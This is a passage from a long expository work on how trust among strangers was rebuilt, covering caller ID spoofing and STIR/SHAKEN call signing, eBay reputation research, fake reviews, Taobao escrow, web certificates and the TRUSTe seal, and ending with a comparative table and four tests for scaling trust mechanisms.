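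Caller ID began on a limited basis in New Jersey in October 1988. New Jersey Bell, which sold the service, later reported that requests for call traces had fallen by 49 per cent in Hudson County over six months and by 18 per cent across the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller’s Phone Number*. The company had also planned to test blocking and tracing features there at the same time, which may account for part of the fall. Victims who could read the caller's number themselves also had less reason to ask for a trace, even if the calls continued. Still, the fall in Hudson County is large, and it fits the simple explanation that people make fewer abusive calls when their numbers are displayed.

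State regulators settled the privacy dispute in different ways. California banned caller ID unless customers could block the display of their own numbers. New York refused to let Rochester Telephone offer it without that option, while Pennsylvania required blocking only for the police and for agencies that helped victims of domestic violence. Federal rules that took effect in December 1995 let anyone hide their number on an interstate call for free by dialling a short code first. Recipients could then decide whether to answer a call with a hidden number.

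### How the displayed number became easy to fake

Caller ID was trustworthy at first because callers did not supply the number. On an ordinary household line, the telephone company's exchange looked up the number assigned to the pair of wires the call came in on and passed it along. Callers could hide their number, but to show a false one they would have had to tamper with the exchange.

Large businesses were an early exception. A firm with 300 desks might have its own switchboard that sent the telephone company the number to display, usually the main one. This is legitimate, because customers who ring back should reach the front desk. But it meant that the network relied on the caller to supply the correct number.

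Internet calling gave anyone with a computer the same freedom. An internet call begins with a short text message requesting a conversation, and the caller's software fills in the calling number as one of the message's fields. If the carrier that accepts the call doesn't compare the number with its customer records, a false number passes through other carriers to the person who answers. Fraudsters often choose a number with the victim's area code so that the call seems to come from a neighbour or the local school. Angry people who call back then reach the number's real owner.

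Calls also became very cheap. Suppose a call costs a swindler half a cent, and one call in 20,000 reaches somebody who loses 1,000 dollars. A million calls then cost 5,000 dollars and bring in 50,000 dollars. At the 15 cents that Kertz's dismissed worker paid, the same calls would cost 150,000 dollars and the swindler would lose money. The fraud would also be hopeless if an operator had to connect each call.

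In 2010, Congress made it illegal to fake a caller ID number in order to defraud or harm someone. But a victim who knew only the false number could give the police very little help in finding the caller, and many of the callers were abroad.

### How carriers sign calls

In 2019 Congress ordered carriers to adopt a system for checking numbers, called STIR/SHAKEN after two sets of technical standards, and by May 2026 they had been deploying it for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, describes how the system works in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

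A carrier needs permission to sign calls. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions, and a company it has chosen issues a token to each approved carrier. The carrier presents the token to one of 11 certification authorities and receives a digital certificate, which shows other carriers that its signature is genuine. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to present its token again to get a new one.

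When a dentist in Toledo calls a patient, her carrier writes a short record with her number, the patient's number, the time and a letter (A, B or C), then signs it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signed record travels with the call through any carriers in between, along with the address where the public key can be found.

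The patient's carrier fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed the number on the way or copied the record from another call. The carrier can use the result, along with other clues, to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

The letter is an attestation, the carrier's statement about how well it knows the caller:

- A means that the carrier knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number. The dentist gets an A, because her carrier gave her the number.
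- B means that the carrier knows the customer but has not established a right to the number. A call centre might get a B when it displays a client's number that another carrier issued.
- C means only that the call entered the network through this carrier. Many calls from abroad get a C.

An A does not identify the caller or show that the caller is honest. A swindler who sets up a company, rents 1,000 real numbers and pays his bills can qualify for an A on every call. Some telephones mark such calls with a tick or the word "verified", which people can easily mistake for a judgement about the caller. An A also does not show how carefully the carrier checked. The carrier chooses the letter itself, and the customer it is judging is paying it for service.

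The system works only on networks that carry calls as internet data. If a call crosses an older part of the telephone network, it usually arrives without the signed record, even if the first carrier signed it correctly.

### Signed robocalls

In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 per cent of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had recorded. The share was 38.0 per cent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and 44.9 per cent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its data come from hundreds of carriers that use its products, so the national share may differ. TNS, which sells call analysis, reported in February 2026 that large carriers sign much more of their traffic than small ones.

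An A, the best rating, is of some use to the receiving carrier. In the August data, 1.6 per cent of calls with an A were robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recording, against 7.8 per cent of calls with a C. But TransNexus found that the ten signing carriers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. The figure was 87.7 per cent in January, though the drop may reflect little more than a change in which ten carriers made the list.

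TransNexus recommends that receiving carriers keep a record of how each signing carrier's calls turn out and trust its letters accordingly. This would work like a credit rating for the carriers that vouch for calls, and it is possible only because each signature identifies the carrier that made it.

Unwanted calls remain very common. Americans received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, or about 12 per person, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail, which sells robocall protection, also counts welcome calls such as pharmacy reminders, so the number of fraudulent calls is much smaller.

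### Carriers that vouch carelessly

A carrier that gives out A attestations too freely has little to lose. Suppose a small carrier can earn 20,000 dollars from a swindler's calls, and its honest business is worth 15,000. Even certain disconnection from the network would not deter it, especially if the owner can register a new company the next month. If its honest business were worth 200,000 dollars, a one-in-ten chance of disconnection would be enough to offset the gain.

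Carriers trace suspicious calls backwards, each one reporting which carrier handed it the call. Kertz's maintenance men did this work inside one exchange, but it now depends on the cooperation of many firms, including the one the swindler paid for service.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules to deter carriers from vouching carelessly for calls. Existing rules require a carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the carriers it receives calls from aren't passing on large amounts of illegal traffic. The proposal would replace that loose duty with specific checks and give the Governance Authority closer oversight of the carriers that sign calls. It would also write the three attestation levels into federal rules, with requirements for each and a list of prohibited practices. Carriers that serve callers directly would have to choose the attestation level themselves. The FCC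 also proposed to repeal extensions that have let some carriers delay signing.

In a separate proposal adopted in April, the FCC asked what identity checks carriers should make on new and renewing customers. This question matters at least as much, because an A-level attestation can be no more reliable than the carrier's knowledge of its customer. But strict checks would burden small businesses that need a telephone line quickly, and a determined swindler can hire someone with legitimate documents.

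In September the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well each provider deals with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). On 13 November it ordered American carriers to stop accepting calls from eight providers within two days, because the providers had failed to answer several requests to trace calls (Telecompaper, 2026, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*). Providers have 24 hours to answer such a request.

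Six days later the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers, to reduce both scam calls and espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet-calling companies must also now make new national-security certifications before they can get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These November rules control who can get numbers, but not how carefully a carrier must check before it gives an A, which the May proposal addresses.

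### Letting it ring

Many Americans now screen calls themselves instead of waiting for the phone network to improve. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that eight in ten generally did not answer their mobile phones when an unknown number called. Most of those people said they would listen to a message if the caller left one. They are again asking callers to identify themselves first, through voicemail instead of an operator.

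Ignoring unknown calls protects people from swindlers, but it also makes it harder for honest callers to reach them. Health departments had this problem in 2020 when they telephoned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Hospitals with test results and banks warning customers about theft have it too. When such callers give up and send a text or a letter instead, the remaining calls from unknown numbers are worse on average, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

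In a 2025 Pew survey, about two thirds of American adults said they received scam calls at least once a week. Signed calls have not yet given them much reason to pick up, because an A rating confirms a number they still don't recognise. Even a familiar voice is weaker evidence of who is calling now that AI can copy voices.

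## The early web: reviews, site certificates and escrow

Buyers on the early web had to trust strangers, as people did when they answered a call from an unknown number, but buyers also had to send money first. On eBay, an auction site that opened in 1995, people could sell under user names they chose, and the winning bidder normally paid before the seller posted the goods. Montgomery Ward's early customers faced similar terms, but many of them could refuse a parcel at the express office or ask the Grange about the firm. Tadelis writes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that many people did not foresee the growth of markets like this.

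eBay's substitute for gossip was its feedback system. After an auction, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. Only two people who had completed an auction together could do this. eBay counted the users who had rated a seller positively, subtracted those who had rated him negatively, and showed the result beside everything he offered for sale. A new account started at zero, with a sunglasses icon next to its name for the first 30 days.

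This was a *reputation system*, a shared record of past dealings that strangers can check before they trade. Like Tappan's ledgers, it raised p, the chance that others hear of a fraud, but customers wrote the entries and anyone could read them for free. Writing entries took time and mostly helped other buyers, so a purely selfish buyer would not have bothered. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback anyway, perhaps out of courtesy, as people say thank you in a shop.

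### What a good name was worth

Early studies of eBay compared the prices that different sellers obtained. These studies could not isolate the effect of a seller's score, because a seller with a high score may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, solved this by having one of the co-authors, John Swanson, sell under several names. Swanson was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and made up 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. He chose at random which lot of each pair to sell under his own name and sold the other under a new one. He described, packed and posted them all with equal care.

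Swanson's established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and his new accounts 56 per cent. Allowing for unsold lots, bidders were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot. However, the data are compatible with anything from no premium to one of about 18 per cent. People who had left him feedback before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on his established account, against 11 per cent on the new ones. Part of the premium may therefore reflect old customers' personal trust in him.

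In a second experiment, the researchers bought items from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what bidders would pay.

Bidders had good reason to care about complaints. Records from one day in 1999 show that sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints left a buyer dissatisfied in 0.7 per cent of sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for sellers with one earlier complaint or neutral rating. The researchers' best guess was that most bidders looked only at the total score and never clicked through to the comments. In 2003 eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings as well, and another study found that complaints affected prices only after that change.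 Still, 35 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect. A careful bidder might also have found the complaints suspicious, because they came from accounts with no history and one seller's two complaints appeared within a minute of each other.

### Baseball cards that were always perfect

A buyer can see whether a postcard is torn, but the value of a modern baseball card depends on wear that is often visible only under a magnifying glass. Professional companies grade the cards from 1 to 10. In May 2001 a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a certified grade of 10 sold on eBay for about 1,450 dollars. Ungraded Griffey cards that their sellers described as a 10 sold for about 94 dollars. Grading cost at most 20 dollars, so a seller who believed his own description would have had the card graded.

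Many buyers did not draw this conclusion. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, followed 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards for about seven months. Buyers paid 33 per cent more for ungraded cards whose sellers claimed a grade of 9, and 51 per cent more for a claimed 10, than for cards with modest claims. Jin and Kato then bought 100 ungraded cards and sent them to a grading company. About half came from the sellers who made the highest claims, and the rest from sellers who made moderate claims or none.

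Four cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit. Nine of these 11 frauds came from the 53 purchases with the highest claims, and two from the other 47. The genuine cards had almost the same average grade in both groups, 7.3 and 7.4.

The ratings helped with part of the problem. Sellers with higher scores made fewer bold claims and were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all. But when they did send a genuine card, its quality was no better than that of cards from lower-rated sellers. Buyers could easily report that a parcel hadn't come, but few could tell a card graded 7 from one graded 8, so feedback comments rarely dealt with quality. Patent medicines had posed the same problem on a larger scale, because customers cannot punish a fraud they don't notice.

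### New names for nothing

One of the sellers who took Jin and Kato's money first completed seven honest sales to build a good score. He then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the records that showed what he had sold. Of his next 27 auctions, 25 were frauds, all within a week, and he abandoned the account. Another seller, who sent a counterfeit, had a net score of 128 before a run of 31 complaints.

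eBay gave a rating for a 5-dollar comic the same weight as one for a computer. Suppose a dealer like Swanson sells 100 lots a month and his good name earns him an extra $1.20 on each. The name is then worth 120 dollars a month to him. If he weighs the future as the village shopkeeper did, that makes 1,080 dollars in all. Should he ruin it, he can open a new account for nothing and keep selling at the lower price, so 1,080 dollars is all he stands to lose. He could take more than that by advertising three laptops he doesn't own at 500 dollars each. The shopkeeper who cheated his village lost his whole trade, because he could not come back the next day as somebody else.

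Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how the ability to change names affects a community. The payoffs resemble those in the model of Milgrom and colleagues. Honest partners earn 1 each, and a cheat earns 2 while his victim loses 1. But after each round, some people leave and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, punishment by the next partner keeps nearly everyone honest, as in the earlier model. If names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer.

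The remedy is unpleasant. Established members must treat newcomers badly, so that starting again costs something. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and established members cheat newcomers with probability q. An established member who cheats another gains 1 today. With probability 0.9 he is still playing tomorrow, now as a newcomer. He then has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established member, who on average costs him 2q. He also gives up the 0.1 chance of meeting a newcomer whom he could have cheated, worth q. His expected loss is

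0.9 × (0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q) = 1.71q

which equals his gain of 1 when q is about 0.58. Established members therefore have to cheat newcomers nearly six times in ten, although most newcomers have done nothing wrong. That wastes about 5 per cent of what everyone could have earned together. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does appreciably better.

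In practice, dues are usually milder. When strangers agreed to swap cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to mail his card first. For Swanson's new accounts, the dues were lower prices. Suspicion can also damage a community where nothing is traded. In the late 1990s, an online support group for parents of premature babies had about 400 members. After a girl who said she was 15 deceived them for months, many stopped posting, the group began checking whether members had premature babies, and the mistrust put off some newcomers.

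A registration fee would also make new names costly, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary give each person exactly one permanent pseudonym for each community. In their carbon-paper analogy, an applicant signs the outside of an envelope with her real name and seals inside it a carbon sheet and a letter stating her chosen pseudonym. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon sheet copies the signature onto the letter. She can then show members a signed pseudonym that the intermediary doesn't know is hers. Encryption can do the same with digital keys. EachNet, an early Chinese marketplace modelled on eBay, simply required a government identity card before anyone could trade, which gave up this privacy.

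### When almost everyone scores 100 per cent

Buyers on eBay had another reason to distrust the scores. Until 2008 sellers could give buyers negative ratings, and some did so to retaliate against buyers who had complained. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) mentions one seller who telephoned a buyer to threaten him and another who sued over a negative rating.

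In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the quality of the marketplace then improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that more candid feedback worked mainly by making existing sellers behave better, since they found no rise in the number of sellers who left the marketplace.

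Ratings remained heavily inflated. Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's internal records to find that the median seller had 100 per cent positive feedback, and that a seller with 98 per cent was in the bottom tenth. In October 2011 buyers left negative feedback on 0.39 per cent of some 44 million transactions but opened a formal dispute on more than 1 per cent, although a dispute takes more effort. Evidently many unhappy buyers did not complain publicly.

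The two economists used this silence as evidence. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both show 99 per cent, but one made 120 sales and the other 150. If disappointed buyers tend to keep quiet, the second seller is probably worse, because only 66 per cent of his buyers left praise, against 82.5 per cent for the first. The median eBay seller scored 67 per cent on this measure. eBay then tested the measure by placing sellers who scored well higher in the search results of randomly chosen buyers, who were significantly more likely to return and buy again. The measure worked partly because sellers couldn't see it. If eBay had published it, sellers would have had a reason to pester buyers for praise.

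Disappointed buyers often blamed eBay as well as the seller, especially if they were new to the site. A cheat therefore drove business away from honest sellers too, as in Akerlof's used-car market, and bore little of that loss.

Ratings also rise when people feel sorry for the person they are rating. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) examines an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply. Some of the rise came from more satisfied customers, but at least 35 to 45 per cent came from customers applying lower standards. A later version of the study reports that the share of workers with a perfect five stars grew from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a worker rated four can lose the next job, so mildly disappointed customers give five, which makes four look even worse. Customers were candid while their ratings were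 private, and scores began to inflate when the site made them public.

### Fake reviews

On eBay, a seller who wanted to praise himself needed a second account and a sham auction. Some later review sites let anybody write about a business without proving they had been a customer. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied Yelp reviews of restaurants in the Boston area, about 16 per cent of which Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more suspicious praise, and chains had less. Restaurants that faced more competition from similar ones received more suspicious criticism. The filter misses some fake reviews and removes some real ones, so 16 per cent is only a rough guide to how many were fake, but it is hard to see why honest customers would produce this pattern of praise and criticism.

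Amazon marks reviews by people who bought the product, so sellers arranged real purchases. In private Facebook groups, they offered to refund anyone who bought an item and gave it five stars, sometimes with a few dollars on top. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected these offers and tracked the products on Amazon. Ratings, review counts and sales rose while a seller was buying reviews. When the seller stopped, the average rating fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that sellers mostly bought reviews for poor products. If they had been trying to get good new products noticed, honest reviews would have kept the ratings high.

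In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site. The seller of a weight-loss supplement had paid a website to write Amazon reviews and keep the product's rating up. The order set a penalty of $12.8 million but suspended nearly all of it because the seller could not pay.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that bans fake reviews, buying or selling them, paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and threats meant to suppress criticism. It took effect that October, and a knowing violation could then carry a fine of up to 51,744 dollars. If a fake review earns a seller 100 dollars, a fine of that size deters the seller as long as the Commission catches about one in 500. But the fine is hard to collect because many of the sellers are in China and can trade under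 a new name.

### Guarantees from the marketplace

A marketplace can also guarantee refunds itself. eBay's early insurance paid up to 200 dollars, minus a 25-dollar deductible, when an item never arrived. Buyers who received a counterfeit baseball card, or one graded 7 instead of 10, usually got no money back. eBay later introduced a much broader guarantee that covered goods that did not match their description.

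*Reputation and Regulations*, by Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, measured the effect of eBay's refund guarantee. eBay already gave a "Top Rated" badge to sellers who met its standards, and buyers paid more to those sellers. The guarantee reduced that premium, as one would expect, because a buyer who can get a refund has less to fear from a seller without a badge. Yet sellers' quality improved, and weak sellers left the site at a higher rate. The study estimated that the guarantee raised the marketplace's total welfare by 2.9 per cent.

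A badge rewards good sellers with higher prices. A guarantee that recovers refunds from the seller reduces g, the gain from cheating. The guarantee also deters a new seller who has no reputation to lose, provided the marketplace can still collect the refund from him.

Buyer protection worked less well at EachNet, the Chinese marketplace that checked identity cards. In October 2001 it promised to reimburse cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98 per cent of sales. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared goods at different prices, because the cut affected some much more than others. Where protection was more generous, sellers received less positive feedback and more official warnings for cheating, and fewer listings ended in a sale. Categories with more protection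 also had fewer sellers.

Their explanation is that protected buyers will pay more, and higher prices make cheating more profitable and attract more cheats. EachNet paid the claims and expelled cheating sellers only after three warnings. It also had no secure online payment system. The two studies use different methods and cover different countries, but their results probably differ largely because of who ultimately paid for the fraud.

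Guarantees also give buyers a chance to cheat. A customer can wear a jacket to a wedding and return it as "not as described". In 2019 eBay let American Top Rated sellers who accepted 30-day returns withhold up to half the refund on items that came back used or damaged (eBay, 2019). According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay also redesigned its badge, partly because it depended so much on buyers' opinions that a careful seller could lose it over a courier strike or a misunderstanding.

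### Escrow on Taobao

Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, opened a rival marketplace called Taobao in 2003. Few Chinese shoppers had credit cards, and courts gave little help to people who had lost small sums. On EachNet, a buyer and seller in the same city might meet to exchange money and goods, but a buyer elsewhere usually had to pay first. In October 2003 Taobao began holding buyers' money until the goods arrived, through a service that became Alipay. An early customer, a student in Xi'an, paid 750 yuan for a second-hand camera from a seller in Japan.

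A sale works like this:

1. The buyer orders a 200-yuan jacket and pays the 200 yuan to Alipay.
2. Alipay tells the seller that it has the money.
3. The seller posts the jacket and enters the courier's tracking number.
4. The buyer opens the parcel and, if satisfied, confirms receipt. Alipay then pays the seller.
5. If the buyer does nothing, Alipay pays the seller automatically after a set time, typically ten days for goods sent by courier.
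6. If the buyer complains before then, Alipay keeps the money while the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, Taobao's staff look at their messages and photographs and decide who gets it.

As with payment on delivery, a seller who sends an empty box earns nothing if he loses the dispute. The automatic payment protects the seller from a buyer who keeps a jacket and never confirms delivery. Both sides still depend on Taobao's staff, who must decide from photographs whether a seam was already torn when the jacket arrived.

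eBay's users could use escrow too, but seldom did. An outside firm's fee and the delay made little sense for a 15-dollar batch of postcards. Swindlers also set up sham escrow websites and recommended them to their victims, who then had to judge an unfamiliar guarantor as well as an unfamiliar seller. Taobao built escrow into every ordinary purchase at no charge to buyers, who had only one guarantor to judge and already knew its name.

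Taobao soon overtook EachNet, which eBay had bought in 2003 and later gave up. Escrow was one reason, and another was that Taobao let sellers list their goods for free.

Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but it doesn't prevent the two from colluding to produce fake reviews. Some Taobao sellers paid people to place sham orders, sent them empty parcels, and collected glowing reviews when the buyers confirmed receipt. The payment went through Alipay to the seller, who then refunded the buyer.

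Buyers and sellers trusted Alipay because they could not trust each other, and it came to hold enormous sums of their money. China's central bank eventually required payment companies to deposit all customers' money with it, which they had done by January 2019. This made sure that Alipay could not lend out or lose the money.

### The padlock

Taobao's escrow does not protect a shopper who has landed on a fake copy of Taobao. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, introduced a way for a browser to check which site it had reached and encrypt the data they exchanged. Browsers later marked such connections with a padlock.

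When a customer opens her bank's website, the bank's computer sends her browser a certificate like those that telephone carriers use. It contains the site's address and public key and is signed by a certification authority. The browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. It checks the signature, checks that the address is the one she is visiting, and makes the site prove that it holds the secret key that matches the public one. Nobody between her and the bank can then read or alter her password.

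The padlock shows that a visitor has reached the address in her browser, but not that whoever runs the site is honest. To get an ordinary certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the address, usually by placing a particular file on the site. A swindler who registers an address that looks like a bank's passes this test because he does control it. Since 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt has issued certificates free of charge, which has made the web much harder to spy on. But a free certificate costs honest people and swindlers the same, so by Spence's rule it cannot separate them. PhishLabs, a security company, found padlocks on 49 per cent of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

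In a study that Google ran in 2021, only 11 per cent of participants correctly understood what the browser padlock meant. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023 with an icon that looks like a pair of sliders.

Authorities also sold a more expensive certificate, after checking that the buyer was a legally registered company. Browsers displayed the company's name beside the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for 100 dollars and bought one of these certificates for another 77 dollars. Browsers then showed the same name for his site as for the payments firm Stripe, which was registered in Delaware. The authority had made no mistake, since Carroll's company existed. By the end of 2019 Chrome and Firefox had stopped showing the name beside the address.

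An authority that signs a false certificate can lose its whole business. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, which made its certificates worthless, and the company went bankrupt within about three weeks of the discovery.

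### The TRUSTe seal

Other seals did claim to show that a site behaved well. TRUSTe, which began in 1997 as a non-profit organisation, let websites display its seal if they paid a fee, published a privacy policy and agreed to its rules. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. Edelman checked popular websites against ratings by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up with new email addresses. SiteAdvisor flagged sites that passed on spyware or sent large amounts of junk mail.

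By SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4 per cent of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. A visitor should therefore have been about twice as suspicious of a site with the seal, although most such sites were harmless. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it did not arise just because simple hobby pages rarely have seals or spyware. However, SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules, and a site could keep its privacy promises while bundling unwanted programs with its downloads.

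Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that the TRUSTe seal attracted the sites that most needed to look trustworthy. Well-known shops gained little from it because their customers already trusted them. Sites that made their money from unwanted software gained a lot, and TRUSTe's checks were too light to keep them out. Edelman also found that sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureaus, which checked applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

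TRUSTe also had little reason to expel anyone, because its income came from the sites it certified. By its own account, it had revoked only two certifications in about ten years. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and stayed in business, later changing its name to TrustArc, whereas DigiNotar had gone bankrupt within weeks of signing false certificates.

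## What the historical cases share and where they differ

DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its failure, while TRUSTe skipped its own checks for years and survived. Guarantors in the earlier cases also differed in how much they lost when they made a mistake, who paid for their work and whom they turned away.

| Case | What people could no longer know | Who exploited it | Main repair | Who paid for it | Roughly how long it took | Who was excluded | How it failed |
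|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cities | A stranger's character, a doctor's skill | Confidence men, diploma sellers | Lodges, state licences | Lodge members, student doctors, patients | 40 to 70 years for medicine | Black applicants and students, many women, the sick and the poor | Boards rarely checked doctors after they qualified |
| Credit reports and banknotes | Whether a distant storekeeper or bank would pay | Bad debtors, counterfeiters | Credit agencies, federal control of notes | Subscribers, national banks | 4 years to the first agency, 30 to a safe currency | Jewish merchants, regions short of cash | Prejudice and malice got into the reports |
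| Mail order and brands | Whether a firm was real and its goods sound | Prize and "green goods" swindlers, medicine makers | Payment on delivery, refunds, brands, fraud laws | Buyers, firms, taxpayers | Under 2 years for payment on delivery, 40 for the law | People far from a railway, small outside traders | Famous brands sold worthless medicine |
| Telephone | Who was calling | Harassers, then robocall swindlers | Tracing, caller ID, call signing | Customers, carriers | 20 years to caller ID, signing still unfinished | Honest callers with unfamiliar numbers | Numbers became easy to fake, and carriers signed carelessly |
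| Early web | Whether a seller would deliver, who ran a site | Sham sellers, fake reviewers, phishing sites | Ratings, escrow, refund guarantees, certificates | Marketplaces, sellers | 8 years to built-in escrow, fake reviews unsolved | New sellers without ratings | Ratings rose until they meant little |

Each time is measured from about when complaints became common to when the repair became routine, and another historian could reasonably change any of them by ten years. Private repairs often came quickly, but passing laws or getting everyone to use the same system was slow.

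### Four tests for scaling

The trust repairs that spread suggest four questions to ask about any new one: whether it covers most of the traffic, whether the guarantor pays when it is wrong, whether a new identity is hard to get, and whether the outcome can be checked. None of the four fits every case, and two need rewording.

Coverage mattered most for banknotes and telephone calls. After the tax of 1865 drove out state banknotes, a shopkeeper could refuse any note that did not match a few familiar designs. People cannot yet refuse unsigned calls in the same way. TNS found that 84 per cent of calls between the largest American telecom companies were signed and verified in the first half of 2025. The share was far lower for other calls, and swindlers were increasingly exploiting small carriers with older equipment.

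A missing signature is a good reason not to answer a call only when nearly every honest call has one. Suppose a town receives 1,000 honest calls a day and 50 fraudulent ones, and none of the fraudulent ones are signed. If carriers sign 55 per cent of the honest calls, people who refuse unsigned calls avoid the 50 frauds but miss 450 honest calls. If carriers sign 98 per cent, they miss only 20.

Some ways of rebuilding trust worked even when few people used them. Tappan's credit agency was useful to its first 133 subscribers, and payment on delivery protected a farmer whether or not his neighbours used it. Wide use is therefore necessary only for mechanisms that rely on people distrusting anything without a mark of approval.

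Guarantors were generally more careful when they lost something by their mistakes. A national bank had bonds on deposit to back its notes, and browser makers could ruin a certification authority in a day. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, forbade users to rely on its certifications, as Edelman pointed out, so a visitor cheated by a certified site could hardly ask TRUSTe for compensation.

The credit agencies don't fit this test. They did not have to compensate subscribers who lost money on a wrong report, yet merchants kept subscribing for decades. The difference is probably that the agencies were paid by the people who relied on their reports and could cancel, whereas TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified. EachNet, the Chinese marketplace, is the opposite exception, because it reimbursed cheated buyers and cheating still grew. A better test is whether the loss falls on somebody who could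 have prevented the fraud. Losing customers can work as well as paying refunds, if those customers are the people who rely on the guarantee.

New identities that were easy to get undermined eBay's ratings, and they still weaken call signing. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) tightened its rules because robocallers had been evading the system through the growing number of internet-calling companies with access to telephone numbers. But making identities harder to get also shuts out honest newcomers, as happened to poor medical students when training became longer.

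Escrow and payment on delivery can work even when sellers can easily change their names. A Taobao seller who ships an empty box under a new name earns nothing if the buyer complains. Reputations and licences deter cheating by threatening future income, so they work best when identities are hard to replace.

Patent medicines and baseball cards provide the clearest evidence that checkable outcomes matter, since buyers seldom noticed those frauds. Privacy seals had the same weakness. JD Supra quotes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attorney as saying that consumers rely on seals because they can't test a company's privacy claims themselves.

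Patients could not judge a midwife's skill, but licensing still saved mothers' lives because examiners could. Similarly, Flexner could look behind the locked laboratory doors of medical schools. Somebody must be able to check the outcome and have a reason to do it, but it need not be the buyer. TRUSTe, by contrast, certified websites' privacy practices mostly on the basis of applicants' own descriptions.

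### Private devices and law

Private devices and laws usually arrived close together. Ward mailed his first catalogue the same year Congress passed the mail fraud statute. The advertising clubs that founded the Better Business Bureaus appeared just as states began to adopt the *Printer's Ink* model law against false advertising. Twelve states passed their first laws against abusive calls between 1966 and 1968, while telephone companies were introducing tracing equipment. In *Institutions*, Douglass North defined the word to include both informal constraints, such as customs and codes of conduct, and formal ones, such as laws and property rights.

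One reason is that private measures can identify a cheat, while courts can punish one who has no legitimate business to lose. State laws against abusive calls, for example, led to far more convictions once telephone companies traced more callers.

Call signing ties industry governance more closely to government regulation. The telephone industry set up the signing system and its Governance Authority in 2018, and Congress made signing compulsory the next year. The authority (STI-GA, 2026) reports that in 2025 it removed many authorised carriers and added many others because of FCC enforcement and other orders. It controls who may sign, but often acts on a regulator's decision.

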